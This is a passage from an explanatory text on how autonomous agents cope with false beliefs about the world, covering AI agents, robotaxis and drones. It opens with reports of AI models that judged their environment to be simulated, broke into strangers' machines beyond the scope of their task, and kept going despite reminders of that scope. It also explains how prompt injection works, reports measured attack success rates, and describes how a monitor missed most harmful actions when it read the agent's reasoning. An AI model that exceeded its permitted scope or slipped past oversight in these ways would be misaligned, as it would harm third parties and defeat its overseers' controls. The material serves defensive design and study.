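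The remaining two models fall between these cases. An internal research model lost its target when the test shut the machine down after 24 hours. It then ran experiments to test whether its internet connection was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. In its notes, it counted 31 per cent of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a separate copy counted 66 per cent. Much later it recognised a real company's name and stopped. The July account described this as encouraging, but in replays from the same point the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated. It treated strangers' machines as part of the exercise, and in 1 per cent of its notes it raised the possibility that they were unrelated.

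Training may have contributed, though Anthropic found no single cause. Many of the models' training environments are simulations, so "this is a simulation" was usually the right answer there, and Anthropic suggests that the models may lean towards it whenever they are unsure. In a simulated replication with 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, against 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, so the replication cannot show what they would do in a real environment.

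All of this comes from a company's study of its own products, which relies heavily on language models to classify the transcripts. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In *prompt injection*, unlike in those incidents, someone sets out to deceive the agent by placing text in a web page, email or file that the agent will read as an instruction. In the Oulu theory's terms, whoever writes the text is the producer and the agent is the receiver.

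An injected instruction usually misleads an agent about who is speaking, whereas a spoofed range sensor misleads it about the world. A language-model agent receives its task and its observations in the same stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a stranger's email for a request from its user. Its estimate of what the user wants is then an illusion in the sense defined earlier. Whoever produces the illusion only needs to put the instruction on a page that the agent is likely to open.

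Measured success rates depend heavily on who is attacking. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that injected instructions succeeded against its browser agent in 23.6 per cent of tests without special protection and 11.2 per cent with it. By November it reported about 1 per cent for a newer model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, though the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero. These figures predate the current models. At a success rate of 1 per cent, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would still have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

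Attacks that reach an agent's own notes are particularly dangerous. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these attacks, describes research in which models were much more likely to follow instructions inserted into their reasoning than the same kind of text elsewhere. An agent that saves its notes and rereads them should therefore protect them at least as carefully as its instructions.

Training a model to ignore injected text and filtering its inputs both make injection attacks less likely to succeed, but neither guarantees that they will fail. A stricter defence tracks *provenance*, meaning where each piece of information came from. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) have one model write a plan from the user's request alone. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the untrusted material. Ordinary software carries out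 the plan, labels every value with its source and checks the labels before each action. For instance, a rule can forbid sending confidential files to a new address that came from an email.

This system completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, a modest drop from the 84 per cent completed by an undefended agent. Its guarantee covers only what its rules cover. If an email gives the wrong date for a meeting, the agent still puts that date in the calendar, because knowing a statement's provenance doesn't establish whether it is true.

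### Checking the state instead of the story

The direct way to reduce false claims of success is to observe the world after acting. Lin and colleagues use the example of a command to turn off the lights, which works 90 per cent of the time. An agent that reports success as soon as it has sent the command is wrong one time in ten. If it reads a light sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time and reports success only when the sensor shows darkness, about one report in 900 is wrong. If it instead reads a status page that merely repeats the last command, one report in ten is still wrong.

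The check therefore has to use a source that the agent's own account cannot influence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that language models used as judges often miss false success, because they read the transcript and treat a long, complicated series of actions as evidence that the task was done. Comparing the database before and after would show that nothing had changed. Such a comparison is easy to set up in a test, where the designer knows what the result should be, but harder for a request such as "tidy up my files".

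The same dependence weakened one of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, when the company tested it on the July incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. It flagged about 50 per cent when the reasoning was removed. The effect was reversed for the internal research model, where the monitor raised the alarm only because the agent had written about the harm it was doing. A designer could run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning and respond to an alarm from either run, though this would produce more false alarms.

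Checking before acting matters as much. An agent can reread a file just before relying on it, or other software can watch the file and report any change. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* includes such an alert among its methods, but the agent still has to make the correction and may ignore the alert, as agents ignored the values in their memories. For security tests, Anthropic asks its partners in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed and to confirm that the task can be solved, since agents tend to search more widely when it can't. The document doesn't report how much either step helps.

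### Assumptions that can fail, and permission to stop

Anthropic also changed how prompts should describe limits, from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet." The old wording added a factual claim to the agent's model of the world. When that claim turned out to be false, the agent could either doubt its instructions or reinterpret everything it saw, and two of the models did the latter. The new wording still applies if the agent turns out to have internet access, and the agent then knows that it has reached a boundary. Anthropic has not published a direct comparison of the two wordings.

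The nearest evidence comes from replays in which Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next move, in 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40 per cent when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. An instruction given once at the start of a run of 1,800 actions may therefore have little effect by the end, and a designer would do better to have the software repeat it before each risky step or enforce it outside the model.

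A designer can also have the agent state its assumptions in a form that observations can refute. Instead of recording "this is a simulation", the agent would record that no address outside a given list should respond, and ordinary code would halt the run if one did. The agent could also write down what it expects a tool to return before calling it, and the difference between the expected and actual output would serve as a crude residual. Published tests of either idea on language-model agents are hard to find.

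There is better evidence for letting an agent stop. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that let it end the task without penalty if it could show that the environment had failed. The agent gave up within four turns in every replay that started when it found its target gone, but within ten turns in 40 per cent of those that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real. The offer worked better before the agent had built up a theory that let it continue.

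The other option is to ask a person, which Lin and colleagues recommend when a request is vague, but this takes the user's time. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained with penalties for unnecessary questions and without some exercises that rewarded only accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found that version much more usable, but Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably made the model behave worse.

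The option to stop also has to work. In January, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task had become impossible and issued the command to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

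## Acting safely while perception is in doubt

The agent that tried to abort its task chose a harmless response, because it was a program and could stop without hurting anyone. For a moving machine, any response to doubt can be dangerous, including stopping. The designer therefore has to decide what the agent should do when it detects that its estimate may be wrong, and check that this response doesn't depend on the same estimate.

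### Six responses and what they assume

| Response | What it costs | What it assumes about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Widen margins | Narrow gaps become unusable | The real error fits inside the wider margin |
| Slow down | Time | Traffic behind can see the agent and slow down too |
| Look again | Time, and sometimes a detour | The new view does not share the old one's error |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Speed, comfort or the task itself | The simpler controller does not need the doubtful estimate |
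| Hand over to a person | Somebody's constant attention | The person understands the situation and has time to act |
| Stop | The task, and other people's way through | The agent can safely stay where it stops |

A drone whose camera may be unreliable can't just stop in mid-air, because hovering requires an estimate of its own movement, which may come from the camera. It could instead use its gyroscopes to stay level and descend slowly until a switch in its landing legs closes on contact with the ground. This needs neither the camera nor a height estimate, but it assumes the drone is above somewhere it can land.

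Handing control to a person may take longer than designers expect. If a distracted person needs three seconds to look up and understand the scene, a car moving at 78 km/h travels 65 m in that time, and it has to drive safely for the whole distance.

### How fast a car can go for what it can see

Slowing down is the easiest response to calculate. A car at speed v travels v × t during its reaction time t, then v²/2a while braking at a. To stop within the distance d that it can see, its speed must be at most

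v = a × (√(t² + 2d/a) − t).

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, braking at 6 m/s² and 50 m of sight, the limit is 21.7 m/s, or 78 km/h.

| Sight | Reaction | Braking | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 78 km/h |
| 20 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 46 km/h |
| 50 m | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 57 km/h |
| 50 m | 1.5 s | 6 m/s² | 62 km/h |

The formula contains a model of the world. If it assumes a dry road and the road is slippery enough to halve the car's braking, a car travelling at 78 km/h will still be doing 55 km/h when it reaches an obstacle 50 m away. The formula also assumes that the obstacle isn't moving towards the car. On a single-track lane, two cars approaching each other each have only half the distance they can see in which to stop.

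The sight distance is the hardest number to supply. A camera may detect a lorry at 50 m but a person in dark clothes only at 20 m, so the car has to drive slowly enough to stop within 20 m. It can't measure sight distance from the objects it has detected, because that leaves out the ones it missed. It can use a map instead. If the map shows a signpost that the camera would normally detect at 50 m, and today the camera detects it only at 30 m, the car should slow down.

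### Moving in order to see

Slowing down gives the sensors time to take more readings, but more readings of the same kind may not resolve the doubt. *Active perception* means choosing actions partly for what they will reveal. The computer scientist Ruzena Bajcsy set out the idea in *Active Perception* (1988), which treats perception as a control problem in which a machine aims, focuses and moves its sensors to get the information it still lacks.

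When the drone's height reading suddenly drops by 2 m, flying on may not show whether the cause is a constant sensor fault or a large flat roof. Flying back over the yard does, because the reading recovers if the cause was the roof and stays 2 m short if it is a sensor fault. The test uses a few seconds of battery. The HAKUTO-R lander could hardly have gone back over the crater rim, because it was descending on a limited supply of fuel.

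A car can use its position in the lane in the same way. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1 m beyond the front of a parked van and half a metre in from its outer side. A camera passing 1 m from the van first sees her when she is 3 m ahead, while one passing 2.5 m from the van first sees her at 6 m. By the formula above, moving over raises the safe speed past the van from 13 to 22 km/h, but it also brings the car closer to oncoming traffic.

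An agent can plan such movements only for doubts that its model can represent. If the drone's model doesn't include sensor faults, flying back has no value in its calculation, so the designer has to build the test in as a fixed rule.

### Active inference and modular designs

*Active inference* is one school's attempt to derive perceiving, looking and acting from a single principle. It grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, and de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, makes the case for it to engineers. The agent has one probabilistic model, which covers how the world changes, what the sensors will report and which states the agent should prefer. Perception adjusts the agent's probabilities to fit its readings. Planning gives each possible course of action a score, the *expected free energy*, and favours low scores:

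expected free energy = risk + ambiguity.

Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the states that the agent predicts and the states that it prefers. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the readings in the predicted states, which is high where the sensors reveal little. (Two further terms in the paper keep plans close to past experience and habit.)

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short unlit path, with a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, or a longer lit path, with a 60 per cent chance. The robot chooses the path with the lower score, which is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Its designer has set the preferred probability of arriving on time at 90 per cent. The unlit path matches this exactly, so its risk is 0, but in the dark the camera's report on whether the way is clear is no better than a coin toss, which gives an ambiguity of 0.69. The lit path has a risk of 0.31 and,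 with a camera that is right 95 per cent of the time, an ambiguity of 0.20. The robot therefore takes the lit path, which scores 0.51 against 0.69 for the unlit one. If the designer raises the preferred probability to 99 per cent, the scores become 1.37 for the lit path and 0.84 for the unlit one, and the robot takes the unlit path.

Most robots and automated cars instead have a *modular* design, with separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their movements, planning and control. De Vries objects that each module has its own objective, that uncertainty is divided among them, and that designers usually have to add information-seeking separately. A failure in one module can also spread to the others.

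Active inference also faces serious objections. De Vries argues that it avoids a separate, hand-made reward function because preferences belong to the model and the agent can learn them. But somebody still has to decide how much punctuality matters, and in the example that decision determines which path the robot takes. The agent also computes ambiguity from its own model. If the model wrongly represents the camera as working in the dark, the unlit path appears unambiguous and the robot takes it. A modular design can include a separate check that doesn't share the main model's errors, but an agent that uses one model for everything has no such check unless the designer adds one from outside.

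The evidence so far doesn't favour switching. De Vries offers no benchmark comparisons and calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated" because the supporting experiments have been small. But his criticism of the connections between modules is fair, and a fatal accident in Arizona illustrates it.

### Tempe: a pedestrian with no past

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had been travelling at about 72 km/h. According to the NTSB, the US government's accident investigators, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 m away. The software then repeatedly reclassified her.

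| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the same two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
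| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the prediction software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Without them it had no direction of travel, so it usually predicted that the object would stay put. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that the object would follow the lane, the usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle there. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

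The software kept changing its label for her, but her successive positions showed that something was crossing the road, and a car should slow down whatever that something is. The designers could also have used the repeated label changes as a sign of doubt. When the label first changed to "bicycle", the car was about 50 m from the point of impact. With the reaction time and braking from the speed example, it needed 43 m to stop.

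The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but took no action for one second. Uber had programmed this pause, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator during it. After the pause, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Because hard braking could no longer do so, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² for the whole 1.2 seconds would have cut that to about 28 km/h, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

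The Volvo's own emergency braking could have been a separate check, but Uber's system deactivated it because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and nobody had designed the brakes to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In these simulations, its braking system avoided her in 17 cases and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three.

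That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also treated her inattention as a typical effect of monitoring automation. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one and seldom checked what they were doing. A handover plan that relies on a person to watch a machine that hardly ever fails wrongly assumes that people can reliably stay attentive.

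Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allowed full braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and made Volvo's system available. Uber told investigators that, by its own estimate, the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

### San Francisco: a fallback that made the injury worse

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses two partly redacted reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. He advises readers to assume that the reports show the company in the best possible light.

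The Cruise car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, but its tracking became intermittent after the other car hit her. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and immediate braking would have avoided any contact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later. By then it had no stable track of a pedestrian and detected only that a patch of road was occupied. It braked because whatever was there might be a person. Uber's software had not allowed for that possibility with unknown objects. The Cruise car still hit her at about 30 km/h, and a front wheel ran over her.

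The software had lost track of the woman, but it first responded safely by stopping the vehicle 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, the vehicle started moving again with her underneath.

The car was trying to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Its collision detector had wrongly reported a side impact, and the software was designed to pull over after a minor one to clear the road for other traffic. The woman had been so close to the car that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. A map error also contributed to the decision to move.

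The car dragged her about 6 m, at up to 12 km/h. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected legs but didn't classify or track them. One wheel spun because her body resisted the car's movement. The software registered this as a fault in the car's motion and stopped the car, still without recognising that anyone was there. Otherwise the car might have gone on for up to 30 m.

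The fallback was to pull over, which required the car to know at least what it had hit, where that was now, and where the car itself was. These are hard to determine just after a collision, when a sensor may be blocked and the last few seconds have violated the model's usual assumptions about how people move. Staying still required far less information. It would have been wrong in some places, such as on a railway crossing, but a designer can mark those on a map beforehand.

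Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. He suggests it didn't because Cruise had been heavily criticized when its stranded cars blocked streets. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a collision. According to NHTSA (2025), the US road-safety regulator, Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the new software.

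### Robotaxis that waited and robotaxis that drove on

Stopping and asking for help went wrong in a different way in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited, and Waymo suspended the service. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped mid-street with hazard lights flashing. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so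 staff may have needed to free them in a particular order.

Each request was reasonable for a single car, but a common cause led many cars to ask for help at once. Suppose 600 cars each ask one question an hour and an answer takes a minute. Ten people can handle that, and 20 leave a comfortable reserve. If a power cut makes every car ask six times an hour, the cars send 3,600 requests an hour and the 20 people can answer only 1,200. Designers therefore have to size a remote service for every car being in doubt at once, or give the cars a way to respond without help. Waymo chose to tell its cars about regional outages so that they can cross more decisively, which shortens the queue but makes the cars depend on that information being right.

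Four months later, a Waymo car erred in the opposite direction. On 20 April 2026, an empty car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit and failed to stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes the regulator's report on the recall of 3,791 cars, whose software "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water". Slowing down was sensible, but the car then had to decide whether to continue, and the surface of standing water gives little sign of its depth. Waymo first restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, which doesn't require them to judge depth.

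Closed roads have caused similar failures. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars drove past signs closing the ramps. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The recalls don't show how often these failures happened per kilometre, so they can't establish whether Waymo's cars are too cautious or too bold overall. The same fleet can be too cautious in some situations and too bold in others.

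### Safety filters and false alarms

Volvo's emergency braking is a simple *runtime safety filter*. Like the filter that Seo and colleagues built for a robot arm, it overrides the main controller when continuing would leave no safe option, but its backup is a fixed action, braking. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a general form of this arrangement. The main controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as engineers can verify the filter and the backup.

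At 54 km/h, with the reaction time and braking given earlier, a car needs 26 m to stop, so the filter has to intervene when the nearest obstacle is about that far away. If the measured distance may be 5 m too long, the filter has to intervene when it measures 31 m. The verification covers the arithmetic and the brakes but assumes the size of that error, and it does not protect against obstacles the sensors miss.

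Larger allowances make the filter intervene more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once in 100,000 km and its filter brakes hard for nothing once in 1,000 km. It makes 100 false stops for every necessary one. If one false stop in 200 leads to a rear-end collision, the filter causes one collision for every two emergencies it handles. That may be acceptable if the emergencies would have killed pedestrians and the collisions only dent bumpers, but not if motorcyclists often follow the car.

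NHTSA (2024) examined 7,632 occasions on which Cruise's software braked hard. It selected them by how sharply the cars slowed, whether or not the braking was justified, so the figure isn't a count of false alarms. It found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten reported crashes involving hard braking, four of which injured vulnerable road users. It found no crashes or injuries in the cases it reviewed of cars becoming stuck, but noted that the danger depends heavily on where a car stops.

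Too many false alarms also tempt people to disable the filter, and Uber's one-second pause partly did this. A car can check an alarm with much less delay. If it waits a tenth of a second for another reading, it travels 2 m at Tempe speeds, compared with 19 m in a full second. The second reading rules out brief glitches, but not a false echo that persists. The car can also brake gently while it checks. Braking at 3 m/s² for a second slows it by 11 km/h, and if the alarm is false, the driver behind sees an ordinary slowdown.

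## Testing the design and saying what has been shown

A car designed to brake gently while it checks an alarm can still fail if its software never raises the alarm or if the gentle braking doesn't slow the car enough. Testers have to measure these two failures separately, in conditions where the software's model is wrong.

### Breaking each assumption on purpose

Testing starts with a written list of the assumptions in the agent's model. The testers then make each assumption false on purpose, record whether the software detects this, and measure what the agent does next. The table gives the expected results for four of the drone's assumptions, based mostly on figures in earlier sections.

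| Assumption | How to break it | Does the software notice? | What does the drone do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range sensor has no bias | Add 50 cm to every reading from mid-flight | Usually not | Descends slowly until its contact switch closes, and lands safely |
| The drone carries no load | Hang a weight from it | Yes, in the average of 100 residuals | Stays within about 2 cm of the right height on average |
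| The ground is level | Fly over gently rising ground and under a power line | No | Hits the line |
| The range sensor always answers | Unplug it | Yes, at once | Hovers on prediction alone and drifts |

The first drone lands safely, but gusts of 18 cm per step typically leave the last one 1.8 m off after 100 steps. Testers who recorded only detections would count the first test as a failure and the last as a success.

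When the software misses a broken assumption, the testers should check what information its monitor receives. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system exposes the relevant state to it. For example, a monitor that receives only a Kalman filter's stated uncertainty will never detect a bad sensor, because it needs the residuals to do so.

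*Fault injection* means deliberately putting faults into a working system. Testers can create a fault at the sensor, for instance by putting tape over a lens. They can also create one in the data, by using software to shift, delay or freeze the readings or by deleting a pedestrian from an object detector's output. Faults at the sensor test the whole chain, including connections that nobody thought to list, while faults in the data are easier to repeat exactly and to vary in size.

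Testers also need to vary how quickly a fault develops. The drone's gate rejects a reading that is suddenly 2 m too long. If the same error builds up by 1 cm per reading, the residuals stay small, as they did over gently rising ground, and the gate lets the readings through. The claim "detects a 2 m sensor error" in a test report would therefore be wrong for errors that develop this slowly.

Combinations of faults are harder to cover. Twenty assumptions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testers can start with pairs of faults that share a cause, such as camera and lidar faults in the same fog. They should also repeat each test with the fallback active, since a fault may occur when the agent is already relying on it.

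### Recordings, false worlds and field trials

In replay, engineers run new software on sensor data from earlier journeys. The data contain real noise and oddities that no one would have thought to simulate, and engineers can compare two versions of the software on the same input. But a recording doesn't respond to what the software does. If the new software brakes at 6 m/s² where the old one kept its speed, after two seconds the car would be 12 m behind the position from which the camera took the next picture. Replay can therefore show when the software would first have reacted, but not how the encounter would have ended. It also can't reveal an error in the estimate unless the engineers have a separate record of the truth.

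A simulation can follow the encounter to its end. The simulated world should deliberately contradict the agent's model, for example with a slope where the agent assumes level ground. Testers can then see how an error grows through the agent's own actions, and repeat events that would be too dangerous on a road. The techniques for creating illusions can also contradict a real machine's model, as when cardboard made a vacuum cleaner map a smaller room. A simulator can't reveal a mismatch that its builders left out. If they gave it the same wrong friction value as the agent's model, the test won't expose the error. Generated video offers more variety, but objects in it may move or vanish for no physical reason.

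Only a field trial can reveal a mismatch that nobody has listed in any form. To do so, it needs a reference that doesn't share the agent's errors, such as surveyed markers or a motion-capture system. A trial that relied on the altimeters of the Airbus near Paris, for example, would have recorded a normal approach. Field trials also need a lot of time, because the worst conditions are usually rare.

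### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a drone makes n test landings without a failure. If each landing fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. After 300 landings without a failure, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 landing in 100 fails.

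The same rule applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. To show a rate below one per million hours, a developer needs about three million hours without a failure. One car would have to run day and night for 342 years, or 1,000 cars for 125 days. The requirement rises to 4.7 million hours if one failure occurs and to 6.3 million if two occur.

A good system can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate equals the target of one per million hours, it has only a 5 per cent chance of running for three million hours without a failure. To have an 80 per cent chance, its true rate must be about one-thirteenth of the target.

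The hours also have to be independent and belong to the same system. A thousand cars in one city meet the same storm on the same afternoon, so their hours provide less evidence than the same number of independent hours. If the developer releases a new version of the software every 100,000 hours, a clean record for one version shows only that its rate is below 30 per million hours. To count hours from earlier versions, the developer must argue that the changes did not make the system worse.

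The most important condition is that the trials resemble use. Suppose the three million hours were all in clear weather, while 1 per cent of real use is in fog, where the software fails once in 1,000 hours. Fog alone then causes 10 failures per million hours, ten times the target, and the trials give no evidence of it. The testing was meant to find out whether the world differs from what the designers assumed, but the calculation assumes that the world matches the trials. ispace's late change of landing site shows how a decision about where to operate can make that assumption false after most of the testing is over.

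Testers can correct for a known condition, such as fog, by testing in it on purpose and weighting the result by how common it is. For conditions nobody has met, they can only estimate how often new ones will appear. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to do this, which he credited to Alan Turing. If testers sort the situations they meet into kinds, the chance that the next situation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds met exactly once, divided by the total number of situations. With 40 such kinds in 10,000 situations, the chance is about 1 in 250. Most new kinds may be harmless. The estimate assumes that future situations come from the same places and seasons as past ones.

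### What the standards ask about perception

The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. It attributes them to "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits in the performance of the electrical and electronic parts. For example, a camera can work as its maker intended and still be unable to show a pedestrian in fog. The standard is not meant for long-established functions, such as airbags, that already have trusted test methods. This first edition is still current, and ISO had a replacement at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

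ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether the developer knows them and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Its later chapters cover residual risk, the decision to release, and monitoring in operation, so the work continues after the vehicle goes on sale.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for vehicle functions that use artificial intelligence. The developer of a neural network that detects pedestrians, for example, has to derive safety requirements for the network and for its training and test data. They then have to look for gaps in those data, such as too few people in dark clothing, and argue from evidence that the remaining errors are tolerable.

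The American standard UL 4600, now in its third edition (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023), covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires the developer to provide a *safety case*, which *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The standard prescribes the topics that the argument must address, including machine learning and sensing of the surroundings, but sets no maximum error or failure rate. The previous edition revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking, the function that kept discarding a pedestrian's history in Tempe.

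Developers handle known and unknown hazards differently in a safety case. For a known hazard such as fog, they can either show that the car slows down enough, or keep the car out of fog and show that it can recognise when fog is forming. Waymo took the second approach after one of its cars drove into floodwater.

The developer can't name a condition for an unknown hazard, so the argument has to rest on how widely the developer searched, how often new kinds of situation still turn up, and how the car behaves when it can't interpret what it senses. The developer also has to keep checking the argument in service. Under UL 4600, this is done with *safety performance indicators*, measurements attached to individual claims. For the claim that the camera detects pedestrians at 50 m in daylight, the indicator counts how often the camera first detects one at less than 50 m. Too many such cases refute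 the claim, even if there has been no crash.

### An audit of Waymo's safety case

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its programme for assisting cars remotely. Waymo said that no other autonomous driving company had completed independent audits of both. According to EVMagz, the auditors examined how Waymo develops and maintains its safety case, including its policies, management and practice. They also inspected the remote assistance operation over several days and found that it followed an industry guide to best practice.

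An audit of this kind is evidence that the company produces and updates its argument in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence that the argument is correct. About a month later, the San Francisco power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff. This shows that a programme can follow best practice and still lack the capacity to respond when a single cause makes many vehicles need help at once, though it doesn't prove that the auditors made a mistake.

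Waymo's crash record is more direct evidence of safety. *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025) reports a peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles, which found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections than with human drivers. Those events are common enough to compare over that distance, but deaths are too rare. Even if there had been none, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 5.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the average on American roads.

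Critics of the company's safety claims, including Koopman, the main author of UL 4600, object that the support for some of the claims is outdated or missing and that the software keeps changing. They also point out that the cars sometimes crash while empty, which makes them look safer in injury statistics because there is nobody inside to hurt. A fairer comparison would adjust for the number of occupants or count injuries to people outside the car separately. The critics also argue that remote assistance staff make safety-critical driving decisions, whatever the company calls their work. A worker who confirms that a car may cross a dark junction is surely making such a decision. These objections don't cancel the large differences the study found, but they limit what it can establish about the software now on the road.

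### Proofs that hold inside a world model

Some researchers want to replace much of this testing with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a design with a world model, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The world model need not be a neural network. The specification states which effects of the AI system's outputs are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model or a bound on the probability of harm in that model.

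The paper grades world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model, and a level 1 model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Human experts have fully audited a level 3 model, and a level 4 model comes with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics. Level 5 also uses no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

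Such a proof can include perception. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) uses four linked probabilistic models to describe a robot that helps people put on a coat. One gives the robot's chance of picking up the coat within 90 seconds. Two others describe the neural networks that judge whether the user is comfortable and the controller that chooses between those networks. The last describes the dressing, in which the robot must decide whether to dress the user quickly or slowly without being able to observe their true state. The paper's tool, ULTIMATE, works out the order in which to analyse the models and passes results from one to the next.

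The proof takes the networks' accuracy as given. Suppose slow dressing fails for 5 per cent of distressed users and fast dressing for 30 per cent, and the robot dresses slowly whenever it perceives distress. If it recognises distress 95 per cent of the time, the verified failure rate for distressed users is 6.25 per cent. If poor lighting in the user's home reduces recognition to 70 per cent, the true rate is 12.5 per cent. The proof is still valid, but only for a robot that recognises distress 95 per cent of the time.

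The main objection to the proposal, made by Hatfield-Dodds in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is that it only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes a similar point about NASA's Perseverance lander, whose guarantee covered its software and not the physical landing on Mars. Schiaparelli is a stronger example because the lander crashed even though its software followed its instructions. A correct proof that the software would follow them would not have prevented the crash.

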